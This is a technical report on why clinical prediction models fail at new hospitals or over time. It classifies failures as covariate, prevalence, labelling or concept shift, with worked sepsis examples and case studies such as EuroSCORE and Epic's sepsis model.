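# Classifying clinical validation failures as covariate, label, prevalence or concept shift

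## Clinical prediction models, validation and the four types of shift

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that takes facts about a patient, called features or predictors, and returns the probability of a medical outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event such as death in hospital. Predictors range from age and blood pressure to the pixels of an X-ray. Doctors use the probability to decide, for example, whom to send for a biopsy. These models often perform worse at a new hospital than at the one where researchers built them, and many also get worse at the original hospital over time. Changes in the patients, the disease or the records can cause such a failure, and a statistical correction that works for one change may not help with another.

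Researchers build a model from development data: the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. They choose the features and fit a function that turns them into a probability. In logistic regression, a common choice in medicine, the function is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

where p is the predicted probability, x₁ to xₖ are the features, each coefficient b gives the weight of one feature, and the intercept a sets the overall level of risk. A neural network replaces the sum with something far more flexible, but its output has the same meaning. Write X for all the features together and Y for the recorded outcome, 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The model is then an estimate of P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the features.

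The team next tests the model on patients whose records were not used to fit it. In internal validation, these patients come from the same population, and their records are often a random share that the team held back. This exposes overfitting, the reliance on patterns that occur in the development sample only by chance. External validation tests the finished model on patients from the target setting, which is another hospital or a later period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that even a good result there shows only how the model performed in that place at that time. Patients and measurement procedures differ between hospitals and change over time, so a model that has done well in tens of places is not guaranteed to do well in the next one.

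### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which clinical papers often call the c-statistic. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

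Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among all patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 40%, about 40% go on to have the outcome. Formally, P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every p, where f(X) is the model's prediction. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. Calibration matters a great deal when doctors act on the predicted risk itself. If the rule is to offer a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, a model that overestimates risk leads to many unnecessary biopsies, even if it ranks patients well.

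Two common summary figures are the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of events by the number the model predicted, and the calibration slope, which falls below 1 when predictions are too close to 0 or 1. Van Calster and colleagues give both for a model of in-hospital death from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but the ratio was 0.65, or about two deaths for every three predicted, and the slope was 0.50. Results varied so widely between cohorts that the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort ran from 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUROC and from 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio. A hospital adopting the model might therefore have seen it predict about four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many.

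Calibration can also worsen over time while discrimination stays fairly stable. EuroSCORE, a model of death after cardiac surgery, kept an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Over that period, its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. This pattern is common in published studies. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) found 15 clinical studies that tried to keep a model working as its data changed over time. All 11 that examined calibration reported a decline, compared with three of the 12 that examined discrimination, and those three all used records from a single Boston hospital.

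Discrimination does fall in some settings, but the size of the drop is little help in identifying its cause. In an external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64. The validation data came from clinical trials, whose patients tend to resemble one another and so are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the make-up of the patient groups. The other two thirds need another explanation.

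### One distribution, written two ways

To say what changed between two settings, statisticians start from the joint distribution P(X, Y), which records how often each combination of features and recorded outcome occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first form, P(X) is the case mix, so far as the features capture it, and P(Y|X) is the risk that the model estimates. The second form starts from the outcome: P(Y) is the frequency of the disease, and P(X|Y) describes how people with and without it present. Guo and colleagues tie the choice between them to the direction of cause and effect. The first suits the prediction of future events, to which the features contribute. The second suits diagnosis from an image, where the disease produces the pixels. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other:

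P(Y = 1 | x) = P(x | Y = 1) P(Y = 1) / [P(x | Y = 1) P(Y = 1) + P(x | Y = 0) P(Y = 0)]

The earliest diagnostic programs applied Bayes' theorem directly, and they soon ran into problems at other sites. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner's group in Salt Lake City published the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. It stored the frequency of each of 33 diagnoses, P(Y), and the frequency of about fifty signs and symptoms within each diagnosis, P(X|Y). Most of the figures came from 452 earlier patients, and the group filled the gaps from the literature and physiology.

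Toronto, Veasy and Warner warned in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963) that the program's disease frequencies "would not necessarily apply" to patients at another clinic. Their own follow-up suggests that the frequencies did not apply at the original laboratory either. The stored frequency for a normal heart was 10%, but normal hearts made up 31.7% of the observations in a new series of 74 patients there. The program's average probability for that diagnosis was 24.1%. The patients' symptoms had raised the estimate most of the way to the observed frequency, and the outdated stored frequency presumably kept it too low.

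Lasko and colleagues report that Warner's model failed on data from other sites. Bruce and Yarnall found the same failure in 1966 with data from three sites. They attributed it to differences in the conditional probabilities, so they did not think the frequency of disease alone explained it. In 1973 the Yale physician Alvan Feinstein went further and called probabilistic diagnosis fatally flawed, because the accuracy of observations, the prevalence of disease and even the definitions of findings varied from site to site. In *An Analysis of Diagnostic Reasoning*, Feinstein (1974) also objected that a calculation can identify a likely disease without demonstrating it or explaining what has happened in the patient. This objection would hold even if every probability transferred perfectly.

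Tim de Dombal, whose group in Leeds had built a Bayesian program for acute abdominal pain, raised a similar doubt in 1981. Large surveys had shown that the prevalence and presentation of disease varied greatly between places, and he questioned whether data from one site could produce a program that worked at others. Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, reports that diagnostic accuracy still rose from 45% to 65% in a study of 16,737 patients at British hospitals that used his program. This is weak evidence that the program's probabilities transferred, because doctors filled in a structured form for the program, and the form alone seems to have improved their diagnoses. Hasman also reports that when the program moved to new sites, referral habits changed the prior probabilities, clinicians interpreted the same terms differently, and the sites needed training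 before the program worked well.

### The four types of shift

These early critics had already identified most of what can change. The modern terms are also defined by what stays the same, and any correction relies on that.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of patient features, P(X), while the risk for patients with given features, P(Y|X), stays fixed. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, where the same diagnostic logic applies to both groups.

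**Prevalence shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. During an outbreak, for example, many more patients have the disease, but their clinical features are similar to those of earlier patients who had it. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. By Bayes' theorem, a patient with the sign has a 47% risk of sepsis at a hospital where 10% of patients have it, and a 67% risk at a hospital where 20% do. A model developed at the first hospital would still predict 47% at the second.

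**Labelling shift** is a change in the rule that produces the recorded outcome. For example, Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium models in which assessment methods ranged from bedside scales to later chart review, and some teams assessed patients once a day while others did so more often. The recorded incidence varied widely. The same patient, confused for a few hours at night, may count as a case at one hospital but not at another.

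**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X) while the definition of the outcome stays the same. New treatments often cause it. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021) note in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* that one-year relative survival in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013. The definition of death did not change, but a patient with the same features at diagnosis was more likely to survive the first year in 2013.

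A difference in disease frequency between two hospitals is not enough to establish prevalence shift, because covariate shift can also change P(Y). For example, a disease might have a risk of 5% in patients under 60 and 20% in older patients. If the share of older patients rises from half to four fifths, this covariate shift raises the overall frequency from 12.5% to 17%, though the risk in each age group stays the same. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres that Van Calster and colleagues describe, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Either covariate shift or prevalence shift could explain that difference.

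Prevalence shift alters P(Y|X), as the sepsis example showed. It multiplies the odds of disease, P(Y = 1|x) / P(Y = 0|x), by the same factor for every patient. In that example the factor is 2.25, whether or not the patient has the sign. From here on, "concept shift" means a change in P(Y|X) that a change in prevalence with fixed P(X|Y) cannot explain.

Labelling shift and concept shift are harder to tell apart, since both appear in the data as a changed P(Y|X). Let D stand for the patient's actual condition, as distinct from the entry in the record. Then

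P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(D = d | x) P(Y = 1 | D = d, x)

with the sum running over the possible conditions d. Concept shift changes the first factor, the link between features and illness. Labelling shift changes the second, the link between illness and record. Hospitals rarely observe D separately, so features and recorded outcomes alone will usually not show which factor moved. An analyst has to find out how each hospital defined and collected the outcome.

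### Names that clash

Authors do not agree on what to call these changes, and they use "label shift" least consistently. In much of machine learning it means a change in prevalence while P(X|Y) stays fixed, and Guan and colleagues use it that way. Guo and colleagues call the same thing prior probability shift. Elsewhere "label shift" means a change in the labelling rule, which researchers in medical imaging call annotation shift. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(Y|X), so for them the improvement in myeloma survival is an example of it.

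A second disagreement is over whether the definitions should require anything to stay fixed. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) defines each type only by what changes, because hospitals differ in several ways at once and some of the differences are unmeasured. Patients referred to a sleep clinic, for example, differ from the general population in ways that nobody has measured. The table shows how each set of definitions classifies the same event.

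| What changed | Term used here | Guan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease frequency only; cases and non-cases look as before | Prevalence shift | Label shift | Label shift, by implication | Prior probability shift |
| The rule for recording the outcome | Labelling shift | Concept shift | Label shift, by implication | Prior probability shift or concept shift |
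| Risk for given features, same outcome definition | Concept shift | Concept shift | Label shift | Concept shift |

The looser definitions can describe messy data, but they drop the condition that justifies a correction. For example, Wan and colleagues classify as prior probability shift a case in which a deep vein thrombosis model from secondary care had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care. Sensitivity is the share of cases that a model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. For a fixed model and threshold, each depends only on the distribution of patient characteristics within one outcome group, P(X|Y). If P(X|Y) had stayed the same, neither would have fallen (nor would the AUROC, for the same reason), so something besides prevalence must have differed between the two settings. Adjusting for prevalence alone would not have corrected that part of the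 failure.

Wan and colleagues also report that earlier work on prior probability shift held P(Y|X) fixed, but that cannot be the right condition. If P(Y|X) is fixed and P(Y) changes, P(X) must have changed, which makes it covariate shift. Guo and colleagues and Guan and colleagues both give P(X|Y) as the fixed part. The remedy that Wan and colleagues propose, putting the new prevalence into the model, also assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed.

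The rest of this report keeps the strict conditions for covariate shift and prevalence shift, avoids the term "label shift", and treats a changed outcome definition as a separate type. It allows P(X) to change under concept shift, although the formulas in Guo and colleagues and Guan and colleagues require it to stay the same. Both papers acknowledge that P(X) can also change in practice, and a hospital with new treatments will often have new patients as well. A documented failure that involves several changes belongs to several types.

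### Certificates

A certificate is a statistical statement, computed from data under stated assumptions, that a model's error or coverage will stay within a bound. Coverage is the share of patients whose true outcome falls inside the range or set that the model predicts. The simplest certificates need only held-out patients. If a model errs on 10% of 2,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one, puts the true error rate below 12.7% with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that future patients come from the same distribution as those 2,000, which Guan and colleagues call standard in classical theory and untenable in practice. Other certificates make weaker assumptions. One may allow P(X) to change, provided that P(Y|X) does not and that every kind of patient in the target setting also occurs in the development data (overlap).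 Another may allow P(Y) to change while P(X|Y) stays fixed. These assumptions concern a place or period with no patients in the development data, and a certificate guarantees nothing in a target setting where its assumptions are false. A hospital that has its own patient records but no outcomes yet can compare its P(X) with that of the development data, but it cannot check P(Y|X) until the outcomes come in.

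## What each type of shift does to discrimination and calibration

Once the target hospital has recorded outcomes, researchers can measure a model's discrimination and calibration there. The four types of shift affect these measures differently. A hypothetical sepsis model with fever as its only feature illustrates how.

At the development hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have a fever, and 60 of these have sepsis. Of the 800 without fever, 40 have sepsis. The model therefore predicts a risk of 30% with fever and 5% without, and its calibration is perfect. The AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 100 patients with sepsis with each of the 900 without, which makes 90,000 pairs. In 45,600 of them (60 × 760), only the patient with sepsis has a fever, so the model ranks the pair correctly. It ranks 5,600 pairs (40 × 140) incorrectly. The other 38,800 are ties and count as half, so the AUROC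 is (45,600 + 19,400) / 90,000 = 0.72. With a single yes-or-no feature, the AUROC equals the average of the sensitivity (60%) and the specificity (84%).

The table shows what happens when four other hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, use the same model unchanged.

| Hospital | Sepsis among patients with fever | Sepsis among patients without fever | AUROC | Cases predicted | Cases recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
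| Development | 60 of 200 (30%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0.72 | 100 | 100 |
| Covariate shift | 240 of 800 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 0.61 | 250 | 250 |
| Prevalence shift | 12 of 164 (7.3%) | 8 of 836 (1.0%) | 0.72 | 91 | 20 |
| Concept shift | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0.57 | 100 | 60 |
| New outcome rule | 20 of 200 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0.57 | 100 | 60 |

Under covariate shift, 800 patients have a fever, perhaps because local doctors send people with fevers to this hospital. Both predicted risks are still accurate, but the AUROC falls to 0.61. Most patients, including most of those without sepsis, now get the same 30% prediction, so specificity drops from 84% to 25%.

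Covariate shift can also raise the AUROC. With 300 fever patients it would be 0.74, and with 475 it would be back at 0.72. A hospital could have more than twice the original share of fever patients and still report the same AUROC and the same perfect calibration. The AUROC depends on how much the patients differ from one another in risk. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of a coronary heart disease model across many cohorts, in which the AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

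Under prevalence shift, sepsis is one-fifth as common, but fever is still present in 60% of patients with sepsis and 16% of those without it. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC therefore do not change. But the predicted risks are far too high, adding up to 91 cases when only 20 occur.

Under concept shift, the risk with fever is only 10%, perhaps because doctors at this hospital treat infections earlier. The AUROC falls to 0.57, and the model predicts three times the actual risk for patients with fever. How much discrimination falls depends on which patients benefit from earlier treatment. If it had halved the risk in both groups, to 15% and 2.5%, the AUROC would be 0.71, and the model would predict twice as many cases as occurred. A prevalence shift from 10% to 5% would produce very similar risks, 16.9% and 2.4%, so it would take a large number of patients to distinguish the two shifts.

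Something similar to a halving of all risks happened with EuroSCORE, which kept ranking surgical patients well as its predicted mortality rose and actual mortality fell. Van Calster and colleagues report the same pattern for models of kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals. Researchers developed the models on patients admitted in 2003 and tracked their performance to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk.

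### Different causes, identical tables

The last two rows of the table have the same numbers for different reasons. At the hospital with the new outcome rule, patients are as ill as those at the development hospital, but a stricter definition counts only 20 of the 60 fever patients with sepsis as cases. A comparable change happened in practice when Sepsis-3 replaced Sepsis-2, and the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction.

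The two tables agree in every cell, so data from more patients would not help an analyst tell the change of rule from the concept shift. If either hospital refits the model to its own records, the new prediction for fever patients will be 10%. After the concept shift, that is their real risk of sepsis under the old definition. After the change of rule, 30% of them still have what the old definition called sepsis, so staff would be wrong to take the lower figure as an improvement.

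The same table can arise in a third way. Suppose half of the 200 fever patients at the development hospital are frail, with a 50% risk of sepsis, and half are robust, with a 10% risk, giving 60 cases, or 30%. Frailty is not one of the model's features. A hospital whose fever patients are all robust would record 20 cases in 200, even with the same treatment and definition of sepsis. This is concept shift because P(Y|X) has changed, but an analyst would call it covariate shift if frailty were among the features. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, make the general point that a changed mechanism, a changed mix of some unmeasured factor and biased selection of patients can all produce "the same statistical signature" yet need different solutions.

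The AUROC alone is even less informative, because it depends on both the case mix and the correctness of the model's coefficients. Simulations in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* show how this can mislead a formal test of whether the development and validation populations are alike, based on the change in AUROC. The test detected a difference when the case mix had changed but the predictor effects were similar, and detected none when the predictors had weaker effects but the patients were more varied, because the two changes offset each other. Methods that attribute a performance drop to particular shifts therefore need more information than the two AUROCs.

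### Causal and anti-causal prediction

The direction of cause and effect between a model's predictors and its outcome gives some indication of whether discrimination or calibration will hold up at another hospital. Most prognostic models are closer to causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its causes, while most diagnostic models are closer to anti-causal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effects.

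If a change in case mix acts directly only on the cause, it produces covariate shift in causal prediction, meaning P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. In anti-causal prediction, the same change produces prevalence shift, meaning P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. Two theorems follow, one about calibration and one about discrimination.

The calibration theorem says that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated if only P(X) changes. For patients with features x, define the model's error as

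ξ(x) = |f(x) − P(Y = 1 | X = x)|

and suppose that it is zero for every x in the development data. Because P(Y|X) does not change, ξ(x) has the same value in the target setting as before. If overlap holds, every x in the target setting also occurs in the development data, so the error is zero for every patient there and its average is zero too. The theorem does not protect discrimination, which is why the AUROC of the sepsis model could fall to 0.61.

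This theorem requires a model's predictions to be exactly right for every kind of patient, which is stricter than the usual definition of calibration. A model that gave all 1,000 patients at the development hospital a 10% risk would be well calibrated by the usual definition, since 10% of them have sepsis. After the covariate shift it would still predict 10%, but 25% of the patients would have sepsis. The theorem does not apply to this model because ξ(x) was never zero. The prediction was 20 percentage points too low for patients with fever and 5 points too high for those without. No published model is exactly right for every kind of patient, so even a pure covariate shift can make a real model less well calibrated.

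By the discrimination theorem, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same if only P(Y) changes. This is because sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold depend only on P(X|Y), the same fact that ruled out a pure prevalence shift for the thrombosis model in primary care. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at all thresholds, so it stays the same too. The target setting must have both cases and non-cases, but the model need not be well calibrated.

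According to the calibration theorem, covariate shift alone cannot explain a loss of calibration if the model's predicted risks were originally correct for every kind of patient and the new population overlaps with the original one.

### How real models compare

If the theorems describe real models reasonably well, the AUROC should vary more from one setting to another for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Data on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models allow a rough test. The measure is the relative change in the part of the AUROC above 0.5:

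δ = (AUROC in the target setting − AUROC in development) / (AUROC in development − 0.5)

For the sepsis model, δ is −0.52 under covariate shift and 0 under prevalence shift. Among the cardiovascular models, the variance of δ was about 8.2 times as high for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

The direction matches the theory, but the evidence is thin. Only 16 of the validations tested diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. Many validations were repeat tests of the same models, so they were not independent, and the interval probably understates the true uncertainty. The data included no measure of calibration, so they can't be used to test whether prognostic models stay calibrated.

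Two of the models that Riley and colleagues discuss fit the pattern. A diagnostic model for deep vein thrombosis, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, was almost perfectly calibrated on average, predicting 1.02 cases for each one observed. For a new population, however, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.38 to 2.72, while the interval for the AUROC was much narrower, from 0.64 to 0.73. QRISK2, a prognostic model for ten-year cardiovascular risk, had an average AUROC of 0.83 across 364 general practices in the UK, with a prediction interval from 0.76 to 0.88. Its calibration was good in all age groups in a sample of 1.1 million women, but that sample pooled the practices, so it does not show whether calibration was equally good in each.

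Other models do the opposite of what the theorems predict. For a prognostic model of death from breast cancer, tested in eight countries, the 95% prediction interval for the calibration slope ran from 0.41 to 1.58. EuroSCORE and the kidney injury models, also prognostic, lost calibration but kept their discrimination. The diagnostic models for ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at oncology centres and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. These results are compatible with the theorems, but they mean that the theorems' assumptions often fail.

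### Mixed predictors and unmeasured causes

Most models use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. A diagnostic model may use age, which raises the risk of the disease, and symptoms that the disease produces. If the target hospital has older patients, P(X) and P(Y) both change, and in general neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) is guaranteed to stay fixed. Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts more common than not in healthcare.

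The type of shift also depends on how patients reach a hospital. Wan and colleagues distinguish selection by features, which produces covariate shift, from selection by outcome, which produces prevalence shift. Selection by both can produce concept shift. Fever is an effect of sepsis, so the model in the example is anti-causal and should in theory face prevalence shift. But doctors who refer patients because of a fever are selecting by the feature. This produces the covariate shift in the table, in which the model keeps its calibration but loses discrimination. Referral may also have contributed to the difference between oncology centres and other hospitals in the ovarian tumour study, since doctors presumably send the more suspicious cases to specialists.

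Unmeasured causes are a more basic difficulty. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, study about the simplest prognostic model possible, in which a person develops the disease if

(T or V) and U

Here T is the marker the model uses, V is all the causes that can take its place, and U is whatever else the disease requires. In their example, the disease is Alzheimer's and the marker is the gene variant APOE ε4. If the three occur independently, the risk is P(U) for people with the marker and P(U)P(V) for people without it. Neither risk depends on P(T), so a population that differs only in having more carriers will have more disease but the same risk for each marker result, which is covariate shift. If U or V becomes more common, the risks change.

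In the worked example, the marker, the alternative causes and the required causes are all somewhat more common in the target population. The risk rises from 30% to 40% for people with the marker and from 4.5% to 8% for people without it. Sensitivity falls only from 69.0% to 68.2% and specificity from 80.4% to 78.2%, so the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.73. Calibration worsens much more than discrimination, even though this is causal prediction, in which the outcome is predicted from its causes. A similar change in unmeasured causes, such as better surgical care, could explain EuroSCORE's record.

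Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply the argument to QRISK3, which succeeded QRISK2 and has up to 22 predictors. The model was developed on British primary care data. Its predictions carry over to another population only if the causes it leaves out, such as environmental exposures and access to preventive care, are equally common there. The paper relies on algebra and simulation, so it does not show how much these causes vary in practice, but they seem unlikely to be equally common everywhere.

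For diagnosis, they reverse the formula so that a test is positive if (D or V) and U, where D is the disease. With fever as the test, V covers the other illnesses that cause a fever, and U is the body's ability to develop one. Suppose flu season doubles the number of patients who have a fever but no sepsis, from 140 to 280. Sepsis is as common as before and sensitivity is still 60%, but specificity falls from 84% to 69% and the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.64. The risk of sepsis for a patient with fever drops from 30% to 18%. Butler and colleagues would call this an anti-causal feature shift, because P(X|Y) changes while P(Y) does not. Under the definitions used here, it is a concept shift that worsens both discrimination and calibration.

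### The spectrum effect

The discrimination theorem assumes that patients with the disease present in the same way everywhere, and that patients without it do too. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of ill or healthy people. Doctors now call the resulting variation in sensitivity and specificity the spectrum effect.

A difference in severity is a common cause of it. Suppose that 50 of the 100 sepsis patients at the development hospital are severely ill, and that 80% of these have a fever, compared with 40% of the 50 milder cases. Together they make up the 60 sepsis patients with a fever in the table. At a hospital with 100 mild cases and no severe ones, sensitivity would be 40% and the AUROC 0.62, even though the prevalence is still 10%. Butler and colleagues give a similar example from lung cancer. If a screening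 programme admits more people, doctors will find some cancers earlier, and a smaller share of patients with cancer will have lost weight.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* why severity and prevalence often change together. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. A person has diabetes, for example, if their fasting glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. A test with measurement error will mostly misclassify people near the cut-off. In a population with lower average glucose, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do tend to be closer to the cut-off, so the test misses a larger share of them. People without diabetes tend to be further below it, so the test correctly classifies a larger share of them. In simulations of this kind, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%.

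The size of the effect depends on the shape of the glucose distribution as well as on prevalence. At a prevalence of 20%, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when glucose values formed a single hump, and 98% and 99% when ill and healthy people formed two separate humps. In these simulations, true glucose is a common cause of the diagnosis and the test result, and its distribution changes between populations. Neither P(Y|X) nor P(X|Y) has to stay fixed under such a change, so neither theorem applies.

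Real tests behave much like the simulated one. Among 6,909 studies in Cochrane systematic reviews, those with higher prevalence tended to report higher sensitivity and lower specificity. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a case were 47% higher than in the quarter with the lowest, and the odds of correctly identifying a non-case were 53% lower. In one review of spiral CT scans for pulmonary embolism, the estimated sensitivity rose from 69% at the lowest prevalence (25%) to 98% at the highest (82%), while specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

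Prevalence itself is unlikely to cause these differences, because adding more patients of the same kind to either group would not change how the test performs in that group. Something else, such as the referral of sicker patients or a different reference standard, probably affects both prevalence and test performance. Since sensitivity and specificity tend to move in opposite directions, the AUROC may change less than either. For the CT scans, the average of sensitivity and specificity falls only from 83% to 78%. This may partly explain why the AUROCs of diagnostic cardiovascular models were fairly stable even though the theorem's assumption was probably false for many of them.

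At a fixed threshold, a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, which changes the probability of disease after a positive result. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a general practitioner who wants a test for bacterial infection in patients with respiratory symptoms, about 10% of whom have one. A study of 40 infected patients from a hospital clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic gives a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result would then mean a 78% chance of infection. A study in the general population gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers that chance to 50%. Both calculations already use the practice's prevalence of 10%, so adjusting for prevalence cannot remove the difference.

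## Changed patient mix and the guarantees from reweighting

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside validations found poor discrimination, including one at the University of Michigan in 2021, and researchers suspected that the outcome labels were one cause. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied a single definition, Sepsis-3, to 227,091 hospital and emergency encounters at four US health systems. The original model is a logistic regression with the same coefficients everywhere, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites.

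The second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees. Each site tuned it on its own past patients before switching it on. It did better than the original at all four sites, but its results also varied.

| Site | Encounters with sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Median predictions per patient | AUROC, version 2 | Score that catches 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
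| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 93 | 0.82 | 14 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 44% | 83 | 0.85 | 29 |
| Emory | 3.7% | 72% | 16 | 0.90 | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60% | 11 | 0.92 | 35 |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. If staff at Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, they would have caught fewer than 60% of cases.

The AUROC was highest where sepsis was least common. An earlier study of the original model, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023), found the same tendency across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a summary by the University of Michigan IHPI, *Epic sepsis model's ability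 to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### Case mix and its rivals

Prevalence shift alone cannot explain the spread, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged, but covariate shift could, as it lowered the fever model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.61. Wong and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. Michigan and Oregon contributed only tertiary centres, which take complex referrals. Their patients stayed longer and more often developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

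Part of the gap may come from how researchers calculate the AUROC. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the main analysis counts a patient as flagged if any score crosses the threshold. A patient without sepsis who stays for 93 predictions therefore has many more chances of a false alarm than one who stays for 11. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalisations and got an AUROC of 0.86 for version 2 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Length of stay does not explain the whole gap between the four systems, however. When Wong and colleagues scored single predictions against sepsis in the next four hours, Michigan still had the lowest AUROC, at 0.75, compared with 0.86 at both Emory and MetroHealth.

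The outcome labels may also differ between sites, even under one written definition. Sepsis-3 requires organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, and Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture of a body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. Two equally ill patients can therefore get different labels if one hospital orders cultures more readily. The alerts could also prompt staff to order more cultures. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after version 2 arrived, so a large effect is unlikely, but the original model had already been sending alerts at every site.

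A changed patient mix can also change the relation between the features and sepsis. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that, within a single hospital, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the strength of an association, so these percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. But if a vital sign is less strongly associated with sepsis in intensive care, and the model's inputs don't include the ward, a hospital with a larger share of intensive care patients will have a different P(Y|X), which is concept shift.

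The spread between sites was 0.19 for the original model and 0.10 for version 2. The smaller spread may not be due to the local tuning, because version 2 is also a different kind of model and nobody tested it untuned. A better check would compare each site's AUROC with the AUROC expected there if the predicted risks were right, the kind of benchmark used in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. For the fever model, the benchmark and the observed AUROC are both 0.61 under covariate shift, but under concept shift the benchmark is 0.72 and the observed AUROC is 0.57. Case mix looks like a substantial part of the explanation for the Epic model, but its exact share is unknown without such a benchmark.

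### Importance weighting

If only the case mix has changed, importance weighting can use development data to predict a model's performance at the new hospital before any outcomes are available there. It weights each development patient by how common such patients are at the new hospital relative to the development setting.

Let ℓ(x) be the model's average loss among patients with features x. The loss can be any measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Under covariate shift ℓ(x) is the same in both places, because it depends only on the model and on P(Y|X). The target error is then

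R = Σ P_target(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P_dev(x) w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = P_target(x) / P_dev(x)

The last sum is the average of w(x) times the loss over the development data. Computing it requires the features of the target hospital's patients, but not their outcomes.

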